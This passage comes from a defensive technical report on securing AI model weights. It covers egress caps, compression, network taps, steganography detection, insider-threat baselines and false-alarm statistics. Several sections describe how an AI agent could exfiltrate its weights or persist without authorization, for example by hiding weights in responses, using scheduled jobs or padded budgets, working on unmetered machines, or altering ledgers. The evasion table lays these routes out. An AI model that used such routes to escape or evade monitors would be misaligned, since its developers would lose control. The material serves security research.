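The burst allowance has to be much smaller than the model, or an intruder could send the whole thing in one burst.

*T* is easy to overestimate. An intruder can split a theft among data centers as well as servers, so *B* is the sum of the caps at every site the intruder controls. *S* is the size after any compression, which Brown and colleagues found can be a small fraction of the original.

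### Greenblatt's proposal

In 2024 Ryan Greenblatt proposed a much stricter limit in *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits*, published by Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies AI safety. The developer would try to keep the total data that ever leaves its inference servers below the size of the model. Even someone with complete control of those servers could then never upload all the weights.

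Capping outbound data works only if a model's lifetime output is small enough relative to its size. Greenblatt estimated this ratio from the economics of training. Under the scaling rule he used, a developer gets the most capable model for its money by training on about 20 tokens per parameter. He expected a company's best model to handle at most ten to a hundred times as many tokens in use as in training, and possibly fewer, because a company with more demand than that should have trained a better model. He concluded that lifetime output would probably exceed the model's size by no more than a few orders of magnitude. The ratio would be higher for cheaper models trained for heavy use.

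A few orders of magnitude is still far too much, so the developer has to shrink the output. Greenblatt's main method is *arithmetic coding*. The developer keeps a weaker model, one it could afford to lose, both inside and outside the protected data center. The weaker model predicts each token of the stronger model's response, and the servers send only enough information to correct the prediction:

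bits needed for a token = −log₂(probability that the weaker model gave it)

A token takes 1 bit if the weaker model assigned it a 50 percent chance, and about 0.1 bits if the model assigned it 93 percent. Plain English text takes about 32 bits per token.

Greenblatt's example was an imagined GPT-6 with 100 TB of weights that writes a short book for every person on Earth. That is about 800 trillion tokens, or 3,200 TB of plain text, 32 times the size of the model. Compressed to 0.1 bits per token, it would be 10 TB, a tenth of the model's size. The proposal depends on that compression, and Greenblatt called the figure optimistic. Fabien Roger tested the idea on small models and got below 1 bit per token, but 0.1 bits looked unlikely unless the developer also trained the stronger model to write more predictably.

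Other ways to reduce outbound data are simpler. Users already have their own prompts, so these don't need to be sent back. If a model writes several drafts and picks one, the rejected drafts and most of its intermediate reasoning can stay inside. Researchers who use the model heavily can work on nearby servers. Greenblatt also suggested regularly reordering the weights in ways that don't affect the model's output, so that pieces stolen on different days would be hard to fit together.

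The developer also has to count the outbound data reliably. Greenblatt would split the light in the outgoing fiber-optic cable and send it to several separate counters, some made with unusual manufacturing processes to avoid shared hardware backdoors. Each could be a simple device with no internet connection and a display that staff read in person. The cable should be physically unable to carry the weights quickly, in case all the counters fail.

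Greenblatt estimated about a 25 percent chance that compressing output and restricting uploads could cheaply force attackers to break physical security, and about a 60 percent chance that these measures would be a useful defense even without strong guarantees. He said he was not a security expert and that no specialist had reviewed the post, so these numbers are one informed person's guesses.

### Current output volumes

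No leading company publishes the two numbers needed to check Greenblatt's ratio. Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues (2026), in *Text Compression Can Help Secure Model Weights*, estimate that OpenAI generates about 1 TB of text a day and that a leading model is about 1 TB. They started from the roughly one trillion tokens a day handled in November 2025 by OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many companies' models. They assumed that at most half of those tokens were output, at 2 bytes each, and guessed that OpenAI generates four times as much. A commenter on the post started mainly from Google's token counts and estimated 1 to 10 TB of output per data center per day, for models of 1 to 10 TB. Both estimates make *T* roughly a day if an intruder can use all of the output.

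At 1 TB a day, a 1 TB model would produce 365 times its size in a year. That ratio is within Greenblatt's few orders of magnitude but far too high for his strict limit. Even at 0.1 bits per token, total output would exceed the model's size after 160 days. Part of the problem is that models seem to be much smaller than the 100 TB he imagined. The token counts are also from 2025, so current output is probably higher. However, OpenAI's output comes from several models, and a model used only for a company's own research might produce much less relative to its size.

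The post's compression results fall short of what Greenblatt hoped for, but they come from real text. Arithmetic coding with a 7-billion-parameter model shrank two large collections of chatbot conversations to 18 percent of their original size. Small add-ons trained on particular subjects, such as medicine, reduced that to 9 percent. If the developer lowered its cap to match, *T* would rise from one day to about five or ten days.

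Responses can be compressed further if their exact wording doesn't have to be preserved. When the researchers asked a model to rewrite its answers to math and coding problems as briefly as possible, the compressed result was about 3 percent of the original size. They also tried a version of Twenty Questions, in which Anthropic's small model Haiku attempts a problem and then asks the larger Opus ten yes-or-no questions. Only Opus's answers have to leave the protected servers, and they total 10 bits, compared with about 18,000 bits for a typical full response. This method closed 23 to 72 percent of the gap between the two models on easier tests and 7 to 38 percent on harder ones. It would raise *T* to about 250 days if it always worked, but the researchers say it isn't ready for production.

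Egress limits do much less to protect small secrets. A LoRA, an add-on that customizes an existing model, might be only 100 MB. A connection capped at 1 GB a day could transmit it in 2.4 hours.

### Caps at Anthropic and in the SL5 draft

In May 2025, Anthropic announced "preliminary egress bandwidth controls" along with its model Claude Opus 4. The limits were among more than 100 new security measures, and the company described them as more unusual and experimental than the rest. It expected the limits to become low enough over time that removing the model's weights undetected would be very difficult, even for an attacker who had otherwise taken over much of its systems. Anthropic's security systems can also block traffic if unusual bandwidth use suggests a theft.

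According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), setting the limits also forced the company to find out how data was leaving its internal systems. That knowledge may be as valuable as the cap, since a developer can't calculate a residual without knowing the legitimate traffic. Anthropic added that it might eventually have to keep weights on networks with no outside connection.

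The safeguards were not meant to stop attackers working for governments or "sophisticated insiders," people who have or can request access to systems that process the weights. An AI agent working on those systems would have the same kind of access. A cap applies to an agent's traffic too, but only if the agent can't change the cap. Anthropic was still relying on the controls in 2026 but doesn't appear to have published the limits, so outsiders can't calculate *T*.

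The draft SL5 standard by Thiergart and colleagues is stricter. It builds on the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's catalog of security controls, in which control SC-7(10) requires organizations to prevent exfiltration and test their defenses periodically. The draft adds a hardware limit on the data leaving each weight enclave, which is supposed to prevent theft "even if attempts go undetected." Software that monitors traffic and looks for hidden messages would supplement the limit. Larger transfers would have to leave on encrypted drives carried by people. This could make it impractical to train one model across several sites, although the draft speculates about exchanging updates by drive once a day.

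The draft says that all this assumes the model is much larger than the output that has to cross the boundary, and that developers who can't meet this condition need other controls. It also suggests ways to reduce the output. Systems that need a lot of data can move inside the enclave, and servers can remove a model's reasoning before sending its answer. A powerful model could send out only a general plan for an experiment and leave the details to a weaker model outside.

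The draft is mainly for companies whose best models do research internally, a setting that fits the assumption better than a busy public service does. It gives no number for the cap, and its appendix lists the right bandwidth thresholds as an open question.

### Measuring traffic at the boundary

A *network tap* copies the traffic on a cable without disrupting it. *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* (Cankaya, 2026) examines taps as a way for governments to check each other's compliance with AI treaties. These taps therefore have to work even if the data center's owner tries to cheat, much as a developer's meters would have to work even if an agent controlled the developer's servers.

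Cankaya's calculation starts with a cluster of 256 GPUs that generates 385,000 tokens per second. A typical service adds about 250 bytes of formatting to each token when it streams responses, so the cluster would send 0.77 gigabits per second. At that rate, a data center with 200,000 GPUs would send about 600 gigabits per second. Even if the real traffic were 100 times that, hardware for the taps would cost only about $885,000, or roughly 0.01 percent of the cost of a $9.3 billion data center. Similar equipment already records trading at the German stock exchange.

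Cost is therefore not much of an obstacle, but the same numbers make caps look less promising. At 600 gigabits per second, 1 TB leaves in 13 seconds. Nearly all of that traffic is formatting, which a developer could add outside the protected boundary. The text alone, at 4 bytes per token, would still come to about 100 TB a day, far above the estimate of 1 TB a day for all of OpenAI. This is partly because Cankaya assumes every GPU is serving customers at full speed with an efficient model. These estimates differ so much that a developer would have to measure its own output before deciding whether a cap could protect its weights.

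A tap can also record the time and a hash of each message, as in Cankaya's design, while the data center keeps the messages themselves. An inspector can later ask for a message and check it against the recorded hash. The data center's owner can attach its own tap to the inspector's tap to confirm that no secrets are leaving through it.

Information hidden in the timing of messages or in little-used header fields could still get past a tap. Cankaya guesses that about 100 bits per second might remain after countermeasures and considers this the most important unknown. At that rate, sending 1 TB would take more than 2,500 years, but sending a 300-byte instruction to another instance of a model would take 24 seconds. If the guess is right, these channels would be of little use for stealing weights but could easily support the smallest forms of persistence.

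### Weights hidden in ordinary responses

A developer has to send responses to users, and an intruder who controls the inference server can put weights in them. The crudest way is to send long strings of numbers. Karvonen (2024), in *Using an LLM perplexity filter to detect weight exfiltration*, proposed using a language model to check outgoing text and withhold any text to which the model assigns too low a probability. The filter could be useful even if it made many mistakes. If the developer let 100 MB of flagged text through each day to avoid annoying customers, sending out a 2 TB model in that text would still take 20,000 days.

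An intruder can get around such a filter with *steganography*, which hides a message inside something that looks innocent. Whenever two words would fit a sentence about equally well, the intruder could have the server use one to send a 0 and the other to send a 1. The response would read normally, and a recipient who knew the code could recover the bits.

Rinberg and colleagues catch this by checking whether the model would have chosen those words. A language model gives every possible next token a probability, and the server picks one using random numbers generated from a starting value, the *seed*. With the same prompt, weights, settings and seed, the server should pick the same tokens. The developer logs the prompt, response and seed for every request. A separate, trusted server then selects some responses at random and works out which token the seed should have produced at each position.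 This takes much less computing than generating the response did, because the trusted server can check every position in a finished response at once.

Honest servers don't match perfectly, because chips round numbers slightly differently depending on what else they are doing. The researchers sent the same prompt and seed to OpenAI's 4o-mini 1,000 times and merged the responses into a tree. About 95 percent of the points in the tree had only one continuation. For Llama-3.1-8B on their own machine, the figure was 99.8 percent. An intruder can hide information only at the points where more than one token would pass the check:

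most bits an intruder can hide in a token = log₂(number of tokens that would pass)

If only one token would pass, this is zero.

They tested the method on four open-weight models with 3 billion to 30 billion parameters, using 500 prompts from real conversations. For the largest, Qwen3-30B-A3B, an intruder who wanted to avoid detection could use less than 0.5 percent of the traffic's capacity. This is the *f* = 0.005 in the earlier example, which lengthens the theft of a 1 TB model from about one day to more than 200 days. The 0.5 percent is an upper limit that assumes the intruder exploits every opportunity perfectly, so a real theft would probably take longer.

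The paper gives two different per-token false-positive rates. The abstract puts the rate below 10⁻², or 1 percent, while the list of contributions puts it at 10⁻² percent, or 1 in 10,000. The paper has no table of results to show which is correct, but its graphs show the rate in percent, which makes the lower figure more likely. A developer that generates 500 billion tokens a day and checks them all would get 5 billion token-level false alarms a day at the higher rate, or 50 million at the lower.

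The developer can check a small random sample of messages. If 1 percent of messages contain hidden data, a sample of 460 has a 99 percent chance of including at least one of them, and a sample of 12,460 has the same chance of including at least 100. One odd message is weak evidence, so the developer has to combine evidence from many, for instance with sequential tests on the replayed responses. The developer also has to decide whether to total the evidence by user, by machine or across all traffic, and the best choice depends on how the intruder has spread the data.

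A cap mainly rules out *fast* theft, one of the three speeds described earlier. Checking responses can then turn an *intermediate* theft, lasting days or weeks, into a *slow* one that lasts months or years and may deliver an obsolete model. Obsolescence is more reassuring when the concern is commercial theft than when it is unauthorized persistence, because a model that got out after 200 days would no longer be the best available but would still be running where nobody had approved it.

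The benefits of compressing responses and checking them don't multiply. How much an intruder can hide in responses that pass the check depends on the number of tokens, which compression doesn't change. If the developer compressed 1,000 GB of text to 100 GB, the intruder could still hide about 5 GB a day. Compression helps when the intruder ignores the text and sends raw weights up to the cap.

The guarantee also holds only if the logs are complete, the intruder can't choose the seeds or predict which responses the developer will check, and the checking server is secure. The tests didn't cover *speculative decoding*, a common way of speeding up models in which a smaller model drafts the tokens. Some versions of it could give an intruder more room to hide data in responses.

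A more basic gap is that the method detects a server that tampers with a model's output but gives no protection if the model itself reveals its weights. If an agent uses a tool to read the weights file and copies some of the numbers into its answer, the trusted server would replay the same request with the same file contents, get the same answer, and detect no tampering. A filter like Karvonen's might catch plain numbers, and a record of who reads the weights could reveal the agent earlier.

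### Routes that avoid the meter

Egress meters can't detect a copy that stays inside the boundary, and Greenblatt pointed out that an intruder could run the model without monitoring in the developer's own data center. He considered this probably much less bad than losing the weights, but thought it could still cause huge problems.

Data can also bypass the network if someone carries out a storage device. Greenblatt mentioned another route, a small robot that builders hide in the walls to drill its way out later. His precautions include a single entrance, searches of everyone who leaves, and groups of five who watch one another. These mostly guard against human thieves, since a model would need a person's help to move a drive. But if a developer follows the SL5 draft and sends large transfers by drive, an agent might be able to add a file to an approved shipment. The drives therefore need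 their own ledger, which records the size and hash of everything on them.

Weights can also leave from machines outside the metered boundary. Rinberg and colleagues list developers' computers, automated build systems and machines for further training among the possible routes. In one of their examples, someone with valid credentials copies a checkpoint to outside cloud storage. Partners that host a developer's models also hold legitimate copies on their own networks. In 2025, Anthropic required its partners to have equivalent security, but the examples it listed, such as audit logs and access approval, didn't include egress limits.

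Backups are particularly hard to protect with egress limits. Developers usually encrypt them and may store them outside the main data center with weaker protection. If an intruder can copy an encrypted backup from there, only the key, typically 32 bytes long, still has to leave the main data center.

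## Baselines and false alarms: what insider-threat detection teaches

A tripwire on storage, accelerators or traffic needs a rule for which readings are abnormal. Companies have long faced the same problem in monitoring employees, who have legitimate access and do something slightly different every day. Their experience suggests that an AI developer should expect many more false alarms than published test results imply. But a developer can require its agents' jobs to declare their resource use in advance, which a company could not ask of its staff.

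### How a system decides that use is abnormal

An insider-threat system measures how far each person's activity is from a baseline, and usually from several. Microsoft's *Advanced threat detection with User and Entity Behavior Analytics (UEBA)* describes comparing users with their own history, with their peers and with the whole organization. These comparisons have different weaknesses. Someone who has been stealing data since their first day looks normal against their own history, but might still stand out among colleagues. Comparison with colleagues works poorly for someone with an unusual job.

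Analysts can also compare a person's activity with their assigned task. If a manager has told an engineer to move a database, it is normal for the engineer to read all of it, even if other people rarely do.

The system then combines the comparisons into a score. One simple way is to express each as a number of standard deviations and take a weighted average:

score = *w*₁ × distance from own history + *w*₂ × distance from peers + *w*₃ × distance from task

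where the weights add up to 1. Take the agent from the earlier example, which reads about 20 GB a day with a standard deviation of 10 GB, and suppose that one day it reads 80 GB. That is six standard deviations above its own mean. If similar agents average 60 GB with a standard deviation of 20 GB, and the day's task should need 75 GB, give or take 5, the other two distances are both 1. With equal weights the score is 2.7, so a threshold of 3 would not raise an alarm. A system that used the largest distance instead of the average would raise one. The average gives the better answer if somebody simply gave the agent a bigger task, but it would also hide a theft that was visible in only one comparison.

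Commercial products use more complicated formulas. Microsoft's *Understand behavioral analytics* describes an "Investigation Priority Score" that reflects how likely a given user is to perform a given activity.

Some newer detectors use language models. Angdembay (2026), in *How Reliable Are Explanations of Language Models That Detect Insider Threats?*, trained models on written records of ordinary working days and gave a day a high score if the model predicted its record poorly. The scores depended partly on who the worker was, because each record included the worker's place in the organization and a simulated personality profile, and errors in predicting those fields counted toward the score. When Angdembay counted only errors in predicting behavior, the chance that an insider's day of misuse outscored one of the same person's normal days rose from 68 to 85 percent. An AI developer's logs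 contain similar fields, such as the team and the model version, so a detector could easily flag a team for being unusual.

### The CERT dataset

Companies rarely publish records of what their employees do, so researchers mostly test detectors on simulated ones. The standard choice is the CERT Insider Threat Dataset, which Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute and the company ExactData created for a program of DARPA, the US military's research agency. It simulates about 500 days of logons, emails, web browsing, file access and USB drive use at a large organization. It includes a few malicious insiders whose actions are scripted. One logs in after hours and uploads data to WikiLeaks before leaving the company. Another, angry after colleagues are laid off, uploads documents to Dropbox.

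The number of insiders varies a lot between versions of the CERT dataset. According to *The Cert Dataset Decade* (Jurišić and Tomičić, 2026), version 4.2 has 70 insiders among 1,000 users, while version 6.2 has 5 among 4,000. Even in version 4.2, the easier of the two, malicious actions are a tiny share of the total. *Insight-LLM* (2025) counts 7,316 abnormal activities among 32.8 million.

Detectors do very well on the CERT dataset. *Chimera* (Yu, Ma and colleagues, 2025) tested four existing methods on it and measured F1 scores of 0.91 to 0.96. (F1 combines precision with the share of real cases detected, and a perfect score is 1.) The paper also introduced a dataset in which AI agents play the employees of a technology company, a financial firm and a medical institution. The same methods scored between 0.69 and 0.82 when trained and tested on this new data. When trained on CERT and tested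 on the new data, three of the four flagged everything. Their precision was 30 percent only because 30 percent of the test cases were malicious.

One reason for the difference is that researchers tend to choose the easy version. Jurišić and Tomičić reviewed 131 studies and found that nearly half used version 4.2, while less than a quarter used 6.2. They call the result a "performance bubble". They add that studies rarely report how many alerts an analyst would have to review to find one insider, which is probably what a company would most like to know.

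Some tests are easier still. *Log2Sig* (2025) used only 30 users, all known to have behaved abnormally, and added artificial examples of the rare class. *Insider Threat Detection Using GCN and Bi-LSTM* (2025) randomly picked ten of the 2,000 users in version 5.2. In a test on another simulated dataset, *LLMs for Zero-Shot Threat Detection via Structured Risk Indicators* (2026) left out the only two users who had done nothing wrong. Tests like these can show that a method recognizes misuse, but they provide little evidence of how often it would flag innocent users.

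The other reason is that the simulated employees are too simple. In the study by Yu and colleagues, five security experts rated the realism of CERT samples at an average of 1.78 out of 5, compared with 4.25 for logs of real people in a university competition. *OrgForge-IT* (2026) notes that CERT contains no Slack conversations, pull requests or other records that modern workplaces produce in large amounts.

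Glasser and Lindauer, who made the CERT dataset, warned about this from the beginning. In *Bridging the Gap* (2013), they wrote that they had chosen many of the settings on a "largely ad hoc" basis because they had no comparable real data, and that the simulated records were much cleaner than the real ones their program later worked with. They explained that the data can show whether a detector finds, for example, the heaviest users of USB drives, but not whether those people are more likely to be thieves. Some later researchers seem to have overlooked this warning. *A Hybrid Insider Threat Detection Framework Combining Multi-Agent Simulation, Layered SIEM Correlation* (2026), for example, describes CERT as a real enterprise dataset.

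A compromise is to add invented misconduct to real records. Wallnau, Lindauer and colleagues did this for a research program, as they describe in *Simulating Malicious Insiders in Real Host-Monitored User Data*. An AI developer could do the same by placing harmless test copies of a model on its own systems and counting how many its tripwires detect.

### A trial with real employees

The best evidence on real organizations comes from *Insider-threat detection*, in which Erola, Agrafiotis and colleagues (2022) tested a detector for about six months at each of three multinational companies. The detector had three layers. The first was a set of fixed rules, which they also called tripwires, such as a limit on the number of files an employee could decrypt. The second compared each day's activity with the employee's own baseline, and the third looked for unusual patterns in the second layer's alerts.

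At an energy company with 19,786 users, the second and third layers raised 211,654 alerts in 57 days, or about 3,700 a day. This was partly because the researchers deliberately tried a great many kinds of check. With only the checks designed for the company's own test scenarios, the total fell to 378 a day. The data was also more variable than simulated data. A threshold of three standard deviations had been good enough in synthetic tests, but at this company 137,848 alerts exceeded it.

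Many of the alerts correctly identified unusual activity that had an innocent explanation. At an IT services company, one employee triggered a rule by decrypting more than 35,000 files. The company's analysts were surprised and worried that they hadn't noticed, but the employee had been copying non-sensitive files between hard drives for a legitimate reason. Another employee, who triggered the widest variety of alerts, was a recent hire whose records showed a long period of inactivity followed by a sudden start.

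Staff at the energy company had acted out eight insider attacks for the trial, and the detector found one of them. In the other seven cases, the relevant data was either missing or part of the training period, so the detector did better than that count suggests. The second problem could easily affect an AI developer. If an unauthorized instance is already running when the developer starts recording a baseline, the instance's activity will count as normal.

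The researchers had also planned to compare employees with others in the same role, but none of the companies had usable records of employees' roles. Rules were hard to transfer between companies. One company's staff sent so many large emails that it had far more alerts than another, even with higher thresholds.

### Baselines for AI agents

An AI agent often has no history to compare it with. Microsoft builds its baselines from 10 days to 6 months of activity, but an instance of an agent might exist for only an hour. A developer would have to compare it mainly with other instances of the same model doing the same kind of task. This could work quite well if each instance had its own credential, since a developer might run a thousand of them in a day and know their average use to within about 3 percent of a standard deviation.

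The peers also change whenever the developer releases a new model. The closest evidence again comes from Yu and colleagues, who simulated the same technology company with three models playing the employees, all given the same instructions. With OpenAI's model, the simulated employees exchanged an average of 2,829 internal communications, compared with 349 for Google's and 390 for DeepSeek's. DeepSeek's employees often worked late at night, apparently because they were stuck in loops revising documents.

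A change like this can suddenly make a good threshold produce far too many false alarms. Suppose a developer checks 10,000 jobs a day and flags any whose resource use is more than four standard deviations above the mean. If resource use follows a normal distribution, there will be about one false alarm every three days. If a new model's average use is two standard deviations higher, the old threshold will be only two standard deviations above the new mean, and there will be about 230 false alarms a day. The developer could avoid most of them by running the new model on a thousand recorded tasks before release and calculating a new baseline, which an employer can't do with a new employee.

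Training runs cause larger but less frequent bursts. A new run on 5,000 accelerators adds 120,000 accelerator-hours a day, over 600 times as much as the unauthorized instance on eight. Somebody planned that run, though, so the problem is mostly communication. Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic (2022), in *99% False Positives*, interviewed an analyst whose team was puzzled by a flood of unfamiliar network traffic. The networking team, who sat next to them, didn't know what it was either. Someone had installed a new security tool without telling either team.

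Agents are easier to monitor than employees, partly because the developer usually has a written record of what each agent was told to do and which commands it ran. Software can therefore at least try to compare an agent's resource use with its task. The record is less useful when the task is as vague as "make the training code faster," which could reasonably take ten accelerator-hours or ten thousand.

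Second, the developer can refuse to run any job that doesn't declare a *resource budget*, such as 400 accelerator-hours, 2 TB of new files, no outbound data and an end time of 6 p.m. A person or a separate program approves the budget, and the monitoring system compares it with the job's actual use. Limits of zero are particularly valuable. If a job declares no outbound data, even a small transfer is a violation, and the developer doesn't have to estimate a mean or a standard deviation to detect it.

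A weakness of budgets is that cautious people and agents will ask for more than they need. If 10,000 jobs a day averaged five unused accelerator-hours each, the 50,000 spare hours a day could run about 260 unauthorized instances on eight accelerators each, without any job exceeding its budget. The developer could discourage padding by charging teams for what they declare instead of what they use, or by comparing each declaration with those for similar jobs.

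### The base-rate problem

Even an accurate detector produces mostly false alarms if real cases are rare enough. Axelsson (2000) explained this with a medical example. Suppose a test is 99 percent accurate and a disease affects one person in 10,000. Among a million people, 100 have the disease, and the test finds 99 of them. It also wrongly flags 9,999 of the 999,900 healthy people, or 1 percent. Someone who tests positive therefore has only about a 1 percent chance of being ill.

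The general formula, from Bayes' theorem, is

precision = (*b* × *d*) ÷ (*b* × *d* + (1 − *b*) × *f*)

where *b* is the base rate (the share of checks that involve a real case), *d* is the detection rate (the share of real cases that raise an alarm) and *f* is the false-positive rate.

Suppose a developer makes 10,000 job checks a day, or 3.65 million a year, and one check a year involves a real case. With a detection rate of 90 percent and a false-positive rate of 0.1 percent, the checks produce about 3,650 false alarms and an average of 0.9 true alarms a year, a precision of about 0.025 percent.

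Catching more real cases would hardly improve precision, which would be only 0.027 percent even if the system caught them all. The false-positive rate matters far more, and Axelsson concluded that intrusion detection might need an unattainably low one. To get only one false alarm a week, the developer would need a rate of about 0.0014 percent. For half of all alarms to be real, it would need about 0.000025 percent, or one false alarm in four million checks.

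These numbers also show why results on CERT are misleading. *A Hybrid Insider Threat Detection Framework Combining Multi-Agent Simulation, Layered SIEM Correlation* uses the version 4.2 records, which cover 76,622 days of individual users' activity, 966 of them malicious. The same detector, with a 90 percent detection rate and a 0.1 percent false-positive rate, would have a precision of 92 percent there because malicious days make up a larger share of the data.

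Raising the threshold would make the developer miss many real cases. If the residuals follow a normal distribution, a false-positive rate of 0.1 percent means a threshold of about 3.1 standard deviations. A 90 percent detection rate then means that a typical real case is about 4.4 standard deviations above the mean. To get one false alarm a week, the developer would have to raise the threshold to about 4.2 standard deviations. The detection rate would then fall to 57 percent, and precision would still be only about 1 percent.

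### The people who answer the alarms

Investigating ten false alarms a day is feasible. At half an hour each, they would take roughly one full-time job. Erola and colleagues thought about 300 alerts a day was reasonable for a company with more than 20,000 employees. The greater danger is that someone who has dismissed 3,650 false alarms in a year will also dismiss a real one.

Alahmadi and colleagues give the example of the US retailer Target, where newly installed software detected malware during a major theft of credit card data in 2013. A security team in Bangalore passed the alarm on to Minneapolis, where nobody acted on it. (OpenAI dismissed an alert of its own in June 2026.)

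"99% False Positives" reports a survey of 20 people who work in *security operations centers*, the teams that monitor an organization's alarms, and interviews with 21. In the survey, 14 agreed that their tools frequently produced false positives and 2 disagreed. The "99%" in the title is one analyst's estimate of the share of alarms that are false. One survey participant similarly said that 1 in 100 of the alerts investigated was a real threat, but another said 50 in 200.

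An earlier study found that analysts did not consider false positives a serious problem. The interviews suggest this is because people mean different things by the term. Most of the alarms that analysts complained about were *benign triggers*, where the tool correctly detected what it was designed to detect but the activity was legitimate. One analyst had a customer that sold furniture called a "drop table." Those words are also a command for deleting part of a database, so every sale set off an alarm about an attack.

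The distinction matters for resource accounting because a better detector won't eliminate benign triggers. If a crashed job leaves an accelerator's memory full, an alarm about unexplained memory use is correct. The developer would do better to fix the cleanup so that crashed jobs release their memory. A few causes probably account for many such alarms, and fixing them would reduce the false-positive rate without raising the threshold.

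Network monitoring can produce far more than ten alerts a day. *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) analyzed 115 million alerts that a security operations center at a US supercomputing facility collected over four years, or almost 79,000 a day. No team could read all of these, so software has to filter or group them first.

People are reasonably good at judging the alarms they examine. In *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?*, Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese (2026) showed actual alarms to 12 employees of a security operations center and asked whether each indicated a real problem. The employees were right 83 percent of the time but could rarely justify their decisions correctly. The exact figure isn't very reliable because the sample was small and came from one center. If analysts at the hypothetical developer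 were right 83 percent of the time about both real and false alarms, they would still escalate about 620 false alarms a year, and the chance of catching the real case would fall from 90 to 75 percent.

An AI model could do the first round of this *triage*, or sorting alarms by urgency. Suppose a model dismissed 95 percent of false alarms and mistakenly dismissed 5 percent of real ones. That would leave about 180 false alarms a year and a detection rate of 85.5 percent, which would be a good trade if the model performed that well. The developer would need to measure both error rates with planted test cases, because one real case a year is far too few to estimate them from.

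Explanations of the triage model's decisions might also be useful, but they may be hard to trust. Angdembay examined one kind, which identifies patterns inside a detector that are more active on days of misuse. The usual test is to remove those patterns and compare the effect with that of a similar, harmless change. In 33 of 34 runs, a small adjustment to the definition of "similar" was predicted to erase the result, and making the adjustment removed at least 58 percent of the difference or reversed it. If the triage model is the same as the model it is checking, both could also make the same mistake about whether a shortcut is acceptable.

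### Reducing false alarms

The most obvious way to reduce false alarms is to require two signals. Carnegie Mellon's *Common Sense Guide to Managing Insider Risk* recommends combining information from several data sources. If two checks each have a false-positive rate of 0.1 percent and their errors are independent, both will wrongly flag the same legitimate job only once in a million jobs. The table shows how this rule and some others would affect the hypothetical developer with one real case a year.

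| Rule for raising an alarm | False alarms a year | Chance of catching the real case | Precision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One check | 3,650 | 90% | 0.025% |
| One check with a higher threshold | 52 | 57% | 1.1% |
| Either of two independent checks | 7,300 | 99% | 0.014% |
| Both of two independent checks | 4 | 81% | 18% |
| Both checks, if a tenth of the false alarms coincide | 365 | 81% | 0.22% |

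Requiring both checks to trigger is much better than raising the threshold if their errors are independent, but often they won't be. A crashed job can leave files on disk and memory in use, which would trigger both the storage check and the accelerator check. If even a tenth of the false alarms coincide, the two checks will raise false alarms together 100 times as often as independence would predict.

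The 81 percent is also optimistic, because it assumes that a real case has a good chance of triggering both checks. A hidden copy in storage uses no accelerators, and an unapproved client of a running model uses almost no storage. A rule that required unusual use of two different resources would miss both. Similarly, Erola and colleagues found in synthetic tests that mixing different kinds of activity in one check reduced false alarms but missed an attack. A better rule would probably require two records of the same resource, such as the scheduler's list and the accelerator's memory counter.

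Combining signals has worked in some tests. At the energy company in the trial, the insider the detector found was the only user with more than two high-severity alerts on the same day. In *A Hybrid Insider Threat Detection Framework Combining Multi-Agent Simulation, Layered SIEM Correlation*, a system that combined several kinds of evidence had about 22 times the F1 score of a comparison detector at identifying insiders in CERT. However, the comparison detector was trained on only part of the data. It raised just 0.42 false alarms a day but found almost none of the insiders, so a low number of false alarms isn't enough by itself.

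Grouping alarms reduces analysts' work without changing the threshold. If a new model causes 230 alarms in a day, an analyst can investigate them as one case. However, the analyst might dismiss a real alarm grouped with the false ones. To limit this risk, software could check that the explanation fits each job, for instance that the job used the new model and that its resource use was within the range the developer measured before release.

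Another option is to wait for more evidence. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* notes that acting on every signal is costly when attackers are rare, and proposes waiting-time policies for deciding how to respond. Waiting a day is reasonable for a suspicious file in storage, which will probably still be there, but not for a 1 TB transfer that could finish in 13 minutes.

Declared budgets could help more than any of these, because they reduce the variation that causes false alarms. In the calculation above, the real case was 4.4 standard deviations above the mean. If accurate budgets cut the standard deviation in half, the same case would be 8.7 standard deviations above it. The developer could then set the threshold at six standard deviations and still catch the case more than 99 percent of the time, with almost no false alarms. In practice there would be more false alarms,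 because the normal distribution badly underestimates how often jobs crash, loop or run on the wrong data. The developer would also miss cases that fit inside a padded budget or had their own approved budget.

Finally, a developer can enforce declared budgets as hard limits by automatically stopping or pausing any job that reaches its budget. Nobody has to decide whether the job is malicious, but if 0.1 percent of 10,000 daily jobs run over for innocent reasons, the system still interrupts ten legitimate jobs a day. Pausing a 512-accelerator training run for an hour wastes about $1,000 at $2 per accelerator-hour, and researchers who lose work this way will ask for larger budgets or exemptions.

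Different limits could therefore have different consequences. A training run that exceeds its accelerator budget might keep running while its owner is asked to explain. For a job that declared no outbound data, the system could block outbound network access from the start, which would not disrupt the job if the declaration was accurate.

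## Slow, small and unrecorded activity: the limits of detection

Most of the tripwires described so far compare one day's or one job's use with a limit. A person or AI agent who knows roughly where the limit is can try to stay below it or keep the activity out of the comparison. Adding up evidence over weeks can expose some of this activity, but if it is slow or small enough, no test on resource totals can reliably distinguish it from normal variation.

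### How insiders avoid resource alarms

Insider-threat work has made five kinds of evasion familiar, and each has a cost.

| Evasion | Effect on detection | Cost to the evader | Defender's answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Spreading use over time | Each day's excess is within normal variation | Weeks or months of exposure | Add up excesses over long periods |
| Staying small | The whole excess is below the threshold | A weaker model, a partial copy or less computing power | Make normal use steadier, and meter each identity separately |
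| Resembling approved work | The residual is zero | The work has to fit an approved job's budget and end when the job does | Compare what each job produced with what it used |
| Using resources outside the ledger | No meter records the use | Finding those resources and getting the weights to them | Search for unlisted machines and accounts, and meter the boundary |
| Altering the ledger | False records agree with each other | High-level access, and a risk of leaving traces | Independent measurements, and logs that nobody can quietly change |

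Better statistics help detect unauthorized activity that is slow or small, but not activity inside an approved job or on an unmetered machine. That activity shows no excess usage in the records, however long the developer collects data.

A slow theft could be harder for an AI agent to hide than for an employee. An employee can come back every day for two years, but an agent's session may last only an hour, so the agent needs something that survives the session, such as a scheduled job or an account, which appears in other records. If credentials expired every 12 hours, a theft lasting 34 days would need about 68 of them, and each renewal would normally leave a log entry.

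### Adding up small excesses

The standard tool for finding a small, lasting change is the *cumulative sum*, or CUSUM. It keeps a running total of how far each day's reading is above the baseline. To look for a leak of *r* gigabytes a day, the developer calculates

total today = total yesterday + today's traffic − baseline mean − *r*/2

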